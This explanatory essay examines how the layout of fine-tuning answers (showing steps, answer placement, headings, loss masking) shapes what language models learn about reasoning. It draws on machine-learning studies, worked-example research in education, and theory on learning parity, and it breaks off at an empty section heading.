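# Why the layout of training answers changes what a language model learns about reasoning

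## What a training answer is and what its layout can change

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on problems paired with solutions. A training answer is the text the model learns to produce for a given problem. Two training answers can reach the same result by the same arithmetic and still look different. One may show its steps while the other gives only the result. One may also put the result at the top or split the work under headings.

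These differences can change test scores substantially. In *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), rewriting the solutions in a training set raised the LLaMA-2-13B model's score on a standard test of school arithmetic from 46.77% to 56.63%. Researchers disagree about what these gains represent. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether this kind of training "genuinely teaches new reasoning capabilities" or mostly gets models to copy the look of reasoning.

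### Tokens and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, the long first stage, an algorithm goes through a large collection of text and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller collection that the developers choose.

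Take a small word problem. Ana has three boxes of four pens and gives five pens away. How many pens are left? Call the problem x and the tokens of its training answer y₁, y₂, and so on up to yₙ. The loss, the number that training brings down, is

L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, given the problem and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, one with probability 0.2 adds about 1.61, and one with probability 1 adds nothing.

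The sum gives every token the same weight, whether it is the 12 in "3 × 4 = 12", the word "boxes", or the colon after a heading. A model can therefore lower the loss a good deal by predicting recurring phrases correctly, whether or not it gets the numbers right.

In training, the earlier tokens the model conditions on also come from the training answer, not from its own attempt, so it always predicts the 7 after a correct 12. At test time it continues from whatever it has written, even if that is an incorrect 13. Yu and colleagues list this mismatch, called exposure bias, among the built-in limits of supervised fine-tuning.

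### Masking

Developers can use masking to exclude some tokens from the loss. Masking multiplies each token's loss term by 1 if the token should count and by 0 if it shouldn't. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, explains that a masked token stays in the context, where later predictions can still use it, but drops out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to write it.

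The usual practice is to mask the problem and train on the answer alone, but Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, computed the loss over all training tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models, crossing five base models and three data sets with 35 combinations of weight on the prompt and weight on the response. The usual setting never gave the best average score. The best setting beat it by about 6.55% in relative terms, though it will look good partly by luck, because it was picked from 35 settings on the same benchmarks used to measure it. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that full weight on the response pushes a model towards memorising response patterns.

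Masking can also cover part of the training answer. Yu and colleagues describe a method, SFTKey, that masks the whole chain of thought (the intermediate steps written out as text) and trains only on the tokens of the final answer. The text is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learns from a different part of it.

A comparison between two layouts is fair only if both use the same masking. In *MathShikkha*, Ali and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,030 mathematics problems in Bangla, once with the bare answer as the target and once with steps followed by the answer. They masked the problem in both conditions so that a difference in masking could not explain a gap in scores. Training on steps still gave the models far more target text, because the written steps average about 54 words a problem.

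### Why order matters to a model that writes left to right

In the formula, the prediction of each token depends only on the problem and the earlier tokens. For a model that writes left to right, the layout therefore determines what the model can use to predict each part of the answer. If the steps come first, the model predicts the final 7 from the problem together with "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 − 5 =". If the answer comes first, the model predicts 7 from the problem alone, because the steps haven't been written yet.

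Probability theory by itself favours neither order. Write r for the steps and a for the answer:

p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r) = p(a | x) × p(r | x, a)

Putting the answer before or after the working changes what a real network must compute. If the working comes first and ends in "12 − 5 =", the network needs only one subtraction to get 7. If the answer comes first, the network must solve the whole word problem about boxes before it produces the answer's first token. A perfect predictor would lose nothing by answering first, but real networks are not perfect predictors.

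A network can do only a limited amount of computation before that first token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they write. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a trained transformer that writes only a constant number of tokens amounts to a shallow circuit, one in which the number of operations done in sequence does not grow with the problem. No training can raise its accuracy on a task above that of the best shallow circuit. A transformer gains depth only by writing a token and feeding it back in. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T if it writes T steps. Both results concern problems that grow without bound. The pens problem is far below such a limit, and a current model can answer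 it without writing out the steps first. The order of the answer and the reasoning starts to limit the model when the solution gets long.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to give either the reasoning or the answer first. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes left to right, fell by up to 67% in relative terms when the answer had to come first. They changed only the prompt and did not retrain the models, so the loss arises while the model is writing.

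Steps placed after an answer cannot inform that answer at test time, but training on them adjusts the same weights that produce answers. An early result suggests that this can improve accuracy. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that training on full solutions raised accuracy by 10% in relative terms over training on questions and answers alone, even though having the models write out steps before answering lowered it. Those models scored below 7% on hard competition problems, and steps that are mostly wrong do little to help a model reach the right answer.

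On easier problems in the same year, Cobbe and colleagues found that written steps helped immediately. A model with 6 billion weights scored 20.6% when they trained it to write steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. Part of that gap may come from a calculator that filled in results wherever the model wrote an annotated calculation, because it couldn't help a model that wrote no steps.

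The argument from order fails for diffusion language models, because the order of the text on the page is poor evidence of the order in which they produced it. These models start with every position blank and fill in positions in whatever order they are most confident about. In the prompting experiment, the diffusion model LLaDA lost at most 14% when the answer had to come first. Yu, Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that it settles the reasoning before the answer, wherever each sits on the page. However, *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA-8B often settled the answer early. On a set of 500 competition problems, with a fairly short response length, it fixed its answer before half of the reasoning printed above it in 73.9% of responses. Making it work roughly from left to right raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points.

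### Four things that "format" runs together

Researchers use "format" for quite different kinds of changes, and an experiment that makes several of them at once cannot show which one caused the effect. For example, the sample rewrite in *Reformatted Alignment* adds headings, rephrases the solution, and ends with a conclusion that repeats the result.

*Layout* is the answer's division into steps, its headings, and the order and placement of its parts. *Wording* is the choice of phrases for a step. *Content* is the facts, numbers and inferences the answer states. *Dependence structure* is which steps use the results of which earlier steps. In the pens problem, the subtraction uses the 12 that the multiplication produced, so the dependence structure is a chain of two steps.

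The table gives the pens problem five training answers. The right-hand column compares each with the version that shows steps and then the answer.

| Training answer | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps then answer | 3 boxes of 4 pens make 3 × 4 = 12 pens. Giving away 5 leaves 12 − 5 = 7 pens. Answer: 7. | Nothing (the version for comparison) |
| Answer only | Answer: 7. | Content and dependence structure, as well as layout |
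| Answer then steps | Answer: 7. 3 boxes of 4 pens make 3 × 4 = 12 pens. Giving away 5 leaves 12 − 5 = 7 pens. | Layout only |
| Steps under headings | *Total pens.* 3 boxes of 4 pens make 3 × 4 = 12 pens. *Pens left.* Giving away 5 leaves 12 − 5 = 7 pens. Answer: 7. | Layout, with a little wording and content |
| Calculations apart | Find how many pens the boxes hold, then take off the pens given away. Calculations: 3 × 4 = 12; 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7. | Layout and wording |

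Cutting the steps is the most drastic of these edits because it removes content, though it is easy to describe as a change of format. The answer loses both the number 12 and the dependencies between steps. If a model does worse after training on bare answers, the missing content may explain the decline as much as the missing arrangement does.

Moving the answer to the top is the cleanest of the four changes because it keeps every sentence word for word. The 7 still depends on the 12, but a model that writes from left to right now has to write the 7 first. Reordering is harmless when each step still comes after the steps it depends on. For example, if Ana gave two pens to one friend and three to another, the solution would include both 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 12. Neither step uses the other, so they could be written in either order.

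Headings can add information as well as change the layout. A bare "Step 1" adds almost no information, but "Total pens" names the quantity to find before the calculation starts. The model can use that hint in predicting every later token, so a gain from such headings could come from the extra information in them.

Listing the calculations separately from the explanation keeps both sums in the same order, but it moves each sum farther from the sentence that explains it. Those sentences also need rewriting because they no longer contain the numbers.

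### Students and models

Instructional designers worked on layout long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. Much of their research rests on cognitive load theory, which dates from the 1980s. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) reviews the theory. Working memory can handle only a few new items at a time, but familiar material from long-term memory hardly strains it. Someone learning to read English has to assemble the word "characteristics" from its letters, but a fluent reader takes it in as one item. The theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from how complex the material is for the learner, from extraneous load, which comes from how the teacher presents it. Both use the same limited capacity, so poor presentation leaves less of it for learning. This is how the theory explains the worked example effect, the finding that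 beginners often learn more from studying full solutions than from solving the same problems. The theory would also predict that students have trouble with the pens answer that lists its calculations separately, because they have to hold each sentence in mind while looking for the calculation that goes with it.

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) applies all this to models. Critics warn, with some justification, against equating human and machine cognition, and the paper acknowledges their warning.

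One difference between a language model and a pupil is how much data they learn from. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) notes that children learn language from many orders of magnitude less data than language models do. Fine-tuning sets are small compared with pretraining data, but Cobbe and colleagues still trained their models on up to 7,500 problems, going through the set twenty times, while a pupil might study a handful of worked examples in a lesson.

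A model also has to produce the training answer, including its headings, and every unmasked token changes its weights a little. A student can read a worked solution without having to reproduce it, skipping the obvious parts and rereading the hard line.

A transformer also can't spend more computation on a hard line without writing more tokens. It uses the same number of layers to write "boxes" as to write "12". But everything it has written stays in its context, so it has no direct counterpart to a student forgetting the first step while reading the second. A layout that helps both students and models may well help them for unrelated reasons. Classroom findings are a good source of guesses about models, but each guess needs to be tested with its own fine-tuning experiment.

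### The benchmarks

Three collections of mathematics problems supply most of the scores in this field.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems in school arithmetic, each taking two to eight steps.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems from high-school competitions, each with a full solution and a boxed final answer.
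- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour paper of 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, according to its organiser, MAA (the Mathematical Association of America).

The standard score on all three depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on the steps that led to it. The easier sets no longer separate the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Smaller models still have room to improve there. AIME is harder but short. Researchers usually combine the year's two exams, as *USA* (2026), a study of training language agents, does for 2025. Together they have 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

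## How to tell learned reasoning from copied form

A higher score on these benchmarks can have several explanations, ranging from reasoning transfer to surface imitation. Reasoning transfer is improvement that carries over to problems, numbers of steps or layouts that differ from the training data. In surface imitation, the model reproduces the look of the training answers without the computation they display. If a model trained on problems like Ana's pens can solve a six-step version, it has shown some transfer. If it writes "Total pens" and "Answer:" in the right places but its numbers don't follow from the problem, it has only imitated the look of the training answers.

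Many cases fall between learned reasoning and copied form. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Pretraining text contains a lot of worked arithmetic, so a few examples may be enough to get a model to write steps it could already write. Fine-tuning may also teach a procedure that works only on problems like the training ones. Or it may leave the steps no better but make the model more likely to choose the right answer from those it was already giving. All of these raise the score. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants correct answers to familiar questions, but it affects how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

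### The argument from a higher score

The case that a layout teaches reasoning usually has this form:

1. Accuracy rose after training on the new layout.
2. Only the layout of the training answers changed.
3. The scoring was fair to both models.
4. Therefore the model trained on the new layout reasons better.

The rise in accuracy may be partly luck, especially on a 30-question exam, and its size can depend on how the experimenters collect answers. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical questions. Its accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points when it gave one answer per question, and by 9.7 points when they scored the most common of its 64 answers to each question.

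Changing only the layout is difficult. The rewrites in *Reformatted Alignment* changed the wording too, and familiar wording can help a model by itself. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe a similar problem with length. Longer chains of thought may improve results because they are longer, or because they come with a different reasoning structure, harder problems or a different teacher (the model that wrote the training answers).

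Scoring programs usually find the final answer by searching for a fixed pattern, which can unintentionally favour a model trained on that pattern. When Jiang and colleagues ran a version of their experiment on GSM8K, a strict program marked many of the original model's answers wrong because the model had put the number in bold. A more tolerant program gave the original model 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.6%. Anyone relying on the strict program could have mistaken a change in formatting for better arithmetic.

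Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion can be false. Elicitation alone could raise accuracy under fair scoring. Moving the steps ahead of the answer could also raise it, even if the model has not improved at any single step.

### Surface and structure in human learners

Psychologists have studied the same ambiguity in people. A problem in which someone takes seven chairs from four rows of six looks nothing like the pens problem, but you solve both by multiplying and then subtracting. A student who has learned the method should see the resemblance, while one who has only learned what pens problems look like may not.

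In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. The two groups made almost the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but they used different criteria. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that had little visible in common but could both be solved using conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

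Textbook problems that look alike often need the same law, so Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of these were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by their objects, and put two momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their text mentioned energy. A physics professor sorted the problems by law and differed from the researchers' classification on only one. These results come from one novice and one expert, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure how common it is.

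Later work makes the line between experts and novices less sharp. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on structure but still did worse when surface similarity was misleading. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task with whole classes and reported findings that contrast with the original ones. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011), in *Choosing the right solution approach*, point out that novices may also make mistakes because they fail to match a new problem to a type they know perfectly well.

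Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, measured how often people who know a solution use it on a different problem. They gave people a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would do nothing. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads at once. When told to use the story, 76% proposed the converging rays, compared with 8% of people who had read no story. Among people who read another story, with a similar solution but a less similar problem, 49% proposed them.

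In a further experiment, people memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones before they saw the puzzle. Eleven of the 12 people who got a hint that one of the stories might help found the solution, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. The two groups recalled about 32 and 34 of the fortress story's 43 points, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

Those groups were small, but the effect has held up. Pedone (2001) summarises the 1980 experiments and a 1983 series, in which about 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30% solved it after reading a story, and roughly a further 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Reviewing several studies, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people connect two problems unprompted much less often when the problems come from different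 fields and share few surface features.

A learner may therefore fail on an unfamiliar-looking problem either because they never learned the method or because they didn't think to use it. The hint adds almost nothing about tumours or rays, so people who solve the problem only after hearing it probably already had the method. Fine-tuning on a new layout could work on a model in much the same way, raising its score a lot without teaching it a new method.

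### Tests that separate the explanations

A matched control can test whether an improvement came from layout alone. To test informative headings such as "Total pens", an experimenter could train a second model on the same sentences with headings such as "Step 1", and a third on the same sentences with the headings' information worked into the text. If the answers are equally long and only the first model improves, the placement of the information probably caused the gain. This comparison can identify the cause of the gain, but not whether the model learned a method or a habit.

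Problems that need more steps than the training examples test whether a method extends beyond the training data. An experimenter might train a model on problems of two to four steps and test it on problems of eight. Accuracy normally falls somewhat even if the model has learned a general method, because errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting n steps right is qⁿ. With q at 0.95, that is 81% for four steps and 66% for eight. A fall to 65% would therefore be consistent with a general method, but a fall to 10% would suggest that the model had learned something tied to the length of its training answers.

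Another approach is to change the layout at test time. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) did this with the prompt, the text that poses the problem. They fine-tuned two models and tested them with the training format, with a plain-language instruction, and with the bare input. Llama3-8B did about as well with the instruction as with the training format. It did worst with the bare input, but that prompt also contained less information about the task. They also fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining, and matching the training format mattered much more for the early ones.

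The same idea applies to answers, but having to answer first can lower the score even of a model that reasons well, so a drop after that change is weak evidence that the model only copied the form. Renaming the headings or swapping two independent steps is a fairer test, because the steps still come before the answer.

In step-by-step checking, a person or another model grades each step, not just the final answer. This can expose correct answers that follow from bad reasoning. It can't establish that the model used those steps to get its answer, because a model could reach an answer early and then write a valid derivation of it.

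Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, helps to separate a new ability from a more reliable old one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If fine-tuning raises p to 50%, single-attempt accuracy rises 25-fold, even though the model could already solve the problem. If the fine-tuned model instead solves problems that the original failed in hundreds of attempts, elicitation of an existing ability becomes a less convincing explanation. Pass@k works badly for multiple-choice questions, because a random guesser with four options is almost certain to pick the right one within 64 attempts.

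### Form comes early, correct reasoning later

In a study called LIMA, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential account of what fine-tuning teaches. According to the hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly gives it a style and format, which takes only a small number of examples. The LIMA training set had 1,000 examples.

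Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from chat, where judges compare responses without a correct answer to check against. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's chat examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K maths problems. The chat-trained copy scored 14.7% on the GSM8K test, and the maths-trained copy scored 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt to compare their responses to the same problems, chose the chat-trained copy's 84.4% of the time. An evaluation that can favour the less accurate model so heavily is poor support for a claim about reasoning.

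They also found that accuracy rose with the amount of training data, roughly following a power law, P = aD^(1/b), where P is accuracy in per cent and D is the number of examples. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. This curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. The formula can only describe the range they tested, since it would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

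Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from the base model and from models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. The required format was an explanation, a marker and the final answer. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for formatting, calculation and reasoning errors, and one answer could have all three. Formatting errors levelled off by 100 examples, but reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the training set grew.

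This is good evidence that models learn the form of reasoning quickly but need more data to get the steps right. The correlations with total mistakes are weaker evidence. They were slightly higher for reasoning errors (r² of 0.98) than for formatting errors (0.93), but each rests on only four levels of training. The prompt for finding reasoning errors also stated that the response was incorrect, which may have encouraged GPT-4o to find one. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the falling error counts don't establish transfer. A similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems, makes it unlikely that the models had simply seen the test answers in pretraining.

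A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to testing transfer. It used 100 news events from after the model's training data ended, with questions that combined an event with another fact, such as who the father of the year's most-streamed artist is. The prompt supplied the event. The base model answered 34% correctly, a model trained on the LIMA chat examples 48%, and a model trained on other multi-step questions 71%. The chat-trained model is a partial control for learning to answer in an orderly way, which seems to explain some but not all of the gain. But the multi-step training used the same layout as the test, so that model also had the advantage of a familiar format.

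### Better answers with worse steps

In their medical study, Jiang and colleagues directly tested whether better answers come with better reasoning. They used distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. The teacher, a stronger DeepSeek model, wrote chains of thought for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the student, Qwen3-8B, trained on them. This changed the student's wording, content and layout at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any of them.

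On 1,273 test questions, accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. The researchers then took one chain of thought per question, cut it into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. Kimi-K2.6 received the question, the correct answer and that single step, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency. Among the steps it could decide, the share with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's rate was 17.3%.

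The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. GLM-4-32B put the rise at 9.7% to 17.3%, but it abstained often, and whether it was stricter or more lenient than the other judges depends on how those abstentions are counted. The direction of the change is much more certain, since every judge the researchers used found an increase. A clinical expert also checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the student's and 2.4% of the teacher's.

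Layout could have misled the judges, because the original model often numbered its steps and the student wrote smoother prose. The researchers therefore swapped the styles, rewriting the original model's steps as prose and the student's as numbered outlines. The student's error rate was still higher, by an average of 18.6 points per question. When the correct answer was hidden from the judge, the gap was 14.2 points. On questions where both models chose the right option, the error rate was 22.1% for the original model and 37.5% for the student. Keeping only the chains that end in a correct answer, a common way to clean training data, would therefore have left in many of the bad steps.

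The scores improved largely because the fine-tuned model chose differently among options the original model had already been picking. For each question, the researchers ranked the correct option by how often the original model had picked it in 64 attempts. Fine-tuning turned 159 questions from wrong to right in the majority vote, and in 123 of them the correct option had already ranked second. Another 40 questions went from right to wrong. Since each question has only a few options, ranking second is weak evidence that the original model knew the answer. Still, the pattern fits a model that got better at selecting answers while its written explanations became less accurate.

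The student may make extra errors because it picks an option first and then invents reasons for it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues cut each chain short after successive steps, added "The answer is (" and read off the probabilities of the four options. Before any steps, the original model gave an average probability of 0.75 to the option it would eventually choose, and the student gave 0.64. The student's choice also became stable later, after an average of 1.69 steps compared with 1.35 for the original model. Distillation therefore made early commitment less common, which counts against this explanation. But an undecided model would start at 0.25 for each option, and both models settled within two steps on average, so it remains uncertain how much the later steps contribute to the answer.

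The pattern recurred in Llama-3.1-8B and in larger Qwen students, though errors increased less in the larger ones. It did not recur in Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its step errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. On school science questions, where the original student already scored 92.6%, the researchers found no clear change in the steps. On GSM8K, step errors rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, but the teacher's steps were already worse than the original student's, so the student may simply have copied the teacher's faults.

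Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student model can imitate expert prose. This describes medicine better than arithmetic, where a wrong number in one step usually makes the final answer wrong.

### Does fine-tuning memorise or generalise?

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can produce transfer at all. Chu and colleagues (2025) take the pessimistic view in their paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. According to Yu and colleagues, Chu's group saw performance outside the training distribution decline steadily during SFT, on both an arithmetic card game and navigation tasks.

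Other work in the survey supports this. Huan and colleagues (2025) found that models got worse at general tasks after fine-tuning on mathematics. Two studies from 2026 found that models trained on the shortest correct solutions never learned to backtrack from a mistake, while models trained with reinforcement learning did. A model that sees only direct solutions has little opportunity to learn how to recover from a mistake. There is also evidence that training on a handful of solutions with corrupted content can raise scores, which suggests that the form of the solutions accounts for part of the gain.

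Yu and colleagues, however, cite two studies in which supervised fine-tuning increased the number of problems that models could solve when given many attempts, which is hard to explain as a change of style. Yao and colleagues (2026) report that models trained on chains of thought could combine simple skills to solve new and more complex problems. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that with sufficiently varied prompts, supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought could generalise better than reinforcement learning, which directly challenges the claim in Chu's title.

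Researchers may disagree partly because they test models at different points in training. Ren and colleagues (2026) found that performance outside the training distribution first fell and then recovered as training went on. Jin and colleagues (2025) found that it rose and then declined. Yu and colleagues suggest that the two groups used different tasks. In either study, a single test could have supported either view, depending on when it was run.

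In their survey, Yu and colleagues argue that poor generalisation may come from bad conditions rather than from an inherent limit of the method, because long chains of thought, enough training, good data and a strong base model all seem to help. The evidence fits this explanation, but the explanation is hard to refute because its defenders can blame almost any failure on the conditions. The claim would be stronger if researchers specified the right conditions in advance and then tested whether transfer followed.

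The two sides also mean different things by generalising. Sun and Dredze found that training OLMo-1B on one set of questions about whether one statement follows from another helped it with other sets of that kind, but training it on one set of paraphrase questions made it worse at others. Training on classification tasks, where the answer is only a label, cut performance on text-writing tasks by 61.4% on average, while training on text-writing tasks left classification performance about the same. Similarly, one study could find that a layout helps a model with longer problems in the same subject, and another that it makes the model worse at something else, without contradicting each other.

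## Showing the steps: worked examples for people and for models

The biggest choice in laying out a training answer is whether to show the steps at all. Teachers face much the same choice. They can give students a problem to solve on their own, or a worked example, which shows the problem with its full solution for them to study. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) gives a typical worked example. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and the problem is to find the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one without putting the first back. The solution gives 3/5 for the first draw and 2/4 for the second, because two of the four remaining balls are white, and multiplies them to get 3/10.

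### Studying solutions instead of solving problems

In the early 1980s, many prominent educators believed that people learn to solve problems by solving lots of them. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) suspected that beginners who practise this way put their effort into searching for a solution and learn little about the type of problem they are solving.

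They ran five experiments. In the first, more experienced students were better at remembering equations, and at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods. In the other four, some students studied worked examples in between problems they had to solve, while others solved every problem themselves. Studying an example took much less time than solving an equivalent problem, and the students who studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, they took about half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper (2024).

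*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 measurements of the effect from 55 studies, covering students from elementary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48, so the groups with worked examples scored about half a standard deviation higher than the comparison groups. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student with worked examples would do better than about 68% of students without them. That is a solid benefit for such an easy change, though much smaller than the original error rates might suggest.

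In 1989, Chi, Bassok and colleagues reported that students who learned more from worked examples in physics had also done more "self-explanation" while studying, which means explaining the steps to themselves, for instance by working out why a step was valid. The students chose how much to explain, so the stronger ones may simply have done more of it.

Asking students for explanations doesn't reliably help. In the meta-analysis, worked examples with prompts to self-explain produced smaller benefits than worked examples without them. That comparison is partly between different studies, and the ones with prompts may have used harder material or weaker students. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that students who explain when prompted will gain as much as those who do it unprompted.

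### How far the benefit reaches

Sweller and Cooper's students worked faster and more accurately only on problems with the same structure as the ones they had studied. Even modest variations removed the advantage, so the experiments showed no reasoning transfer. The researchers concluded that beginners learn a limited number of problem types, and that general rules may come only after a lot of practice on a wider range.

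People can follow an example very closely. LeFevre and Dixon (1986) gave people written instructions for solving reasoning problems, along with an example that contradicted the instructions. In six experiments, most people consistently followed the example.

Other research is more encouraging about transfer, but the result depends on what worked examples are compared with. Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2013) cite earlier evidence that students transfer more from worked examples than from practising without help. Their own experiment compared worked examples to practice with a computer tutor. The tutored students took longer to learn, but the groups did equally well on the final test and on a later test that included transfer problems.

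Atkinson and colleagues argue that examples matter most at the start, when learners solve new problems by analogy with old ones and begin to form general rules. Fast, automatic performance comes from practice. They recommend several examples of each type of problem, with some variety among them, placed close to matching practice problems.

### Why written steps can make a task learnable

For a model, written steps can turn one hard prediction into several easy ones. Finding the parity of a string of bits is an example. Parity is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 has four 1s, so its parity is 0.

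One training answer could write out the parity of the string so far after each bit, which gives 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0. Call the bits x₁ to x₈ and these running results s₁ to s₈. Then

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ ⊕ xₜ for t = 2 to 8,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The fourth running result, for example, is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. To predict it, the model needs only the third running result and the fourth bit. The rule has just four cases, and every training answer shows it at work seven times.

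A bare training answer contains only the final 0, and that one token depends on all eight bits:

s₈ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ ⊕ x₅ ⊕ x₆ ⊕ x₇ ⊕ x₈

Changing any single bit changes the answer. If the bits are random, a model that uses seven of them correctly and ignores the eighth will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

This makes learning hard because a nearly correct rule scores no better than a useless one. Suppose the model has to discover which of the eight bits count. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, and on random strings every wrong set gives the correct answer exactly half the time, so training can't approach the right set gradually. With the running results written out, the model has to find the right pair among the 15 symbols before the last result, which leaves only 105 possibilities. The reduction is small for eight bits but grows quickly. For 30 bits, there are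 over a billion possible sets but only 1,711 pairs.

Theorists have proved two kinds of result about this. One kind concerns expressive power, which is whether any setting of the weights could solve a task. The circuit theorems described earlier are of this kind. They assume numbers stored with limited precision, and they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Expressive power isn't the obstacle for eight bits, since even a small transformer can store all 256 cases.

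In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) cite two studies of how many examples a model needs to learn parity. Wen and colleagues proved that the number of examples a transformer needs grows only polynomially with the length of the string if the training answers include the steps, but exponentially if they don't. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update when the loss includes the intermediate parities and training supplies the correct earlier ones.

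These proofs assume simplified transformers, random bits, and correct steps that break the task into small pieces. They concern how networks learn, not how much information the examples contain. A person could treat each bare example as a linear equation and work out by hand which bits count, usually from only a few more than eight examples.

Parity is an extreme case too. In most word problems, a rough grasp of the situation improves the guess, so a model trained on answers alone can make some progress. As with parity, though, steps help when each one needs only a few earlier results. The order in which they are written can matter for the same reason, as it does for the digits in long addition.

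### Training on steps or on bare answers

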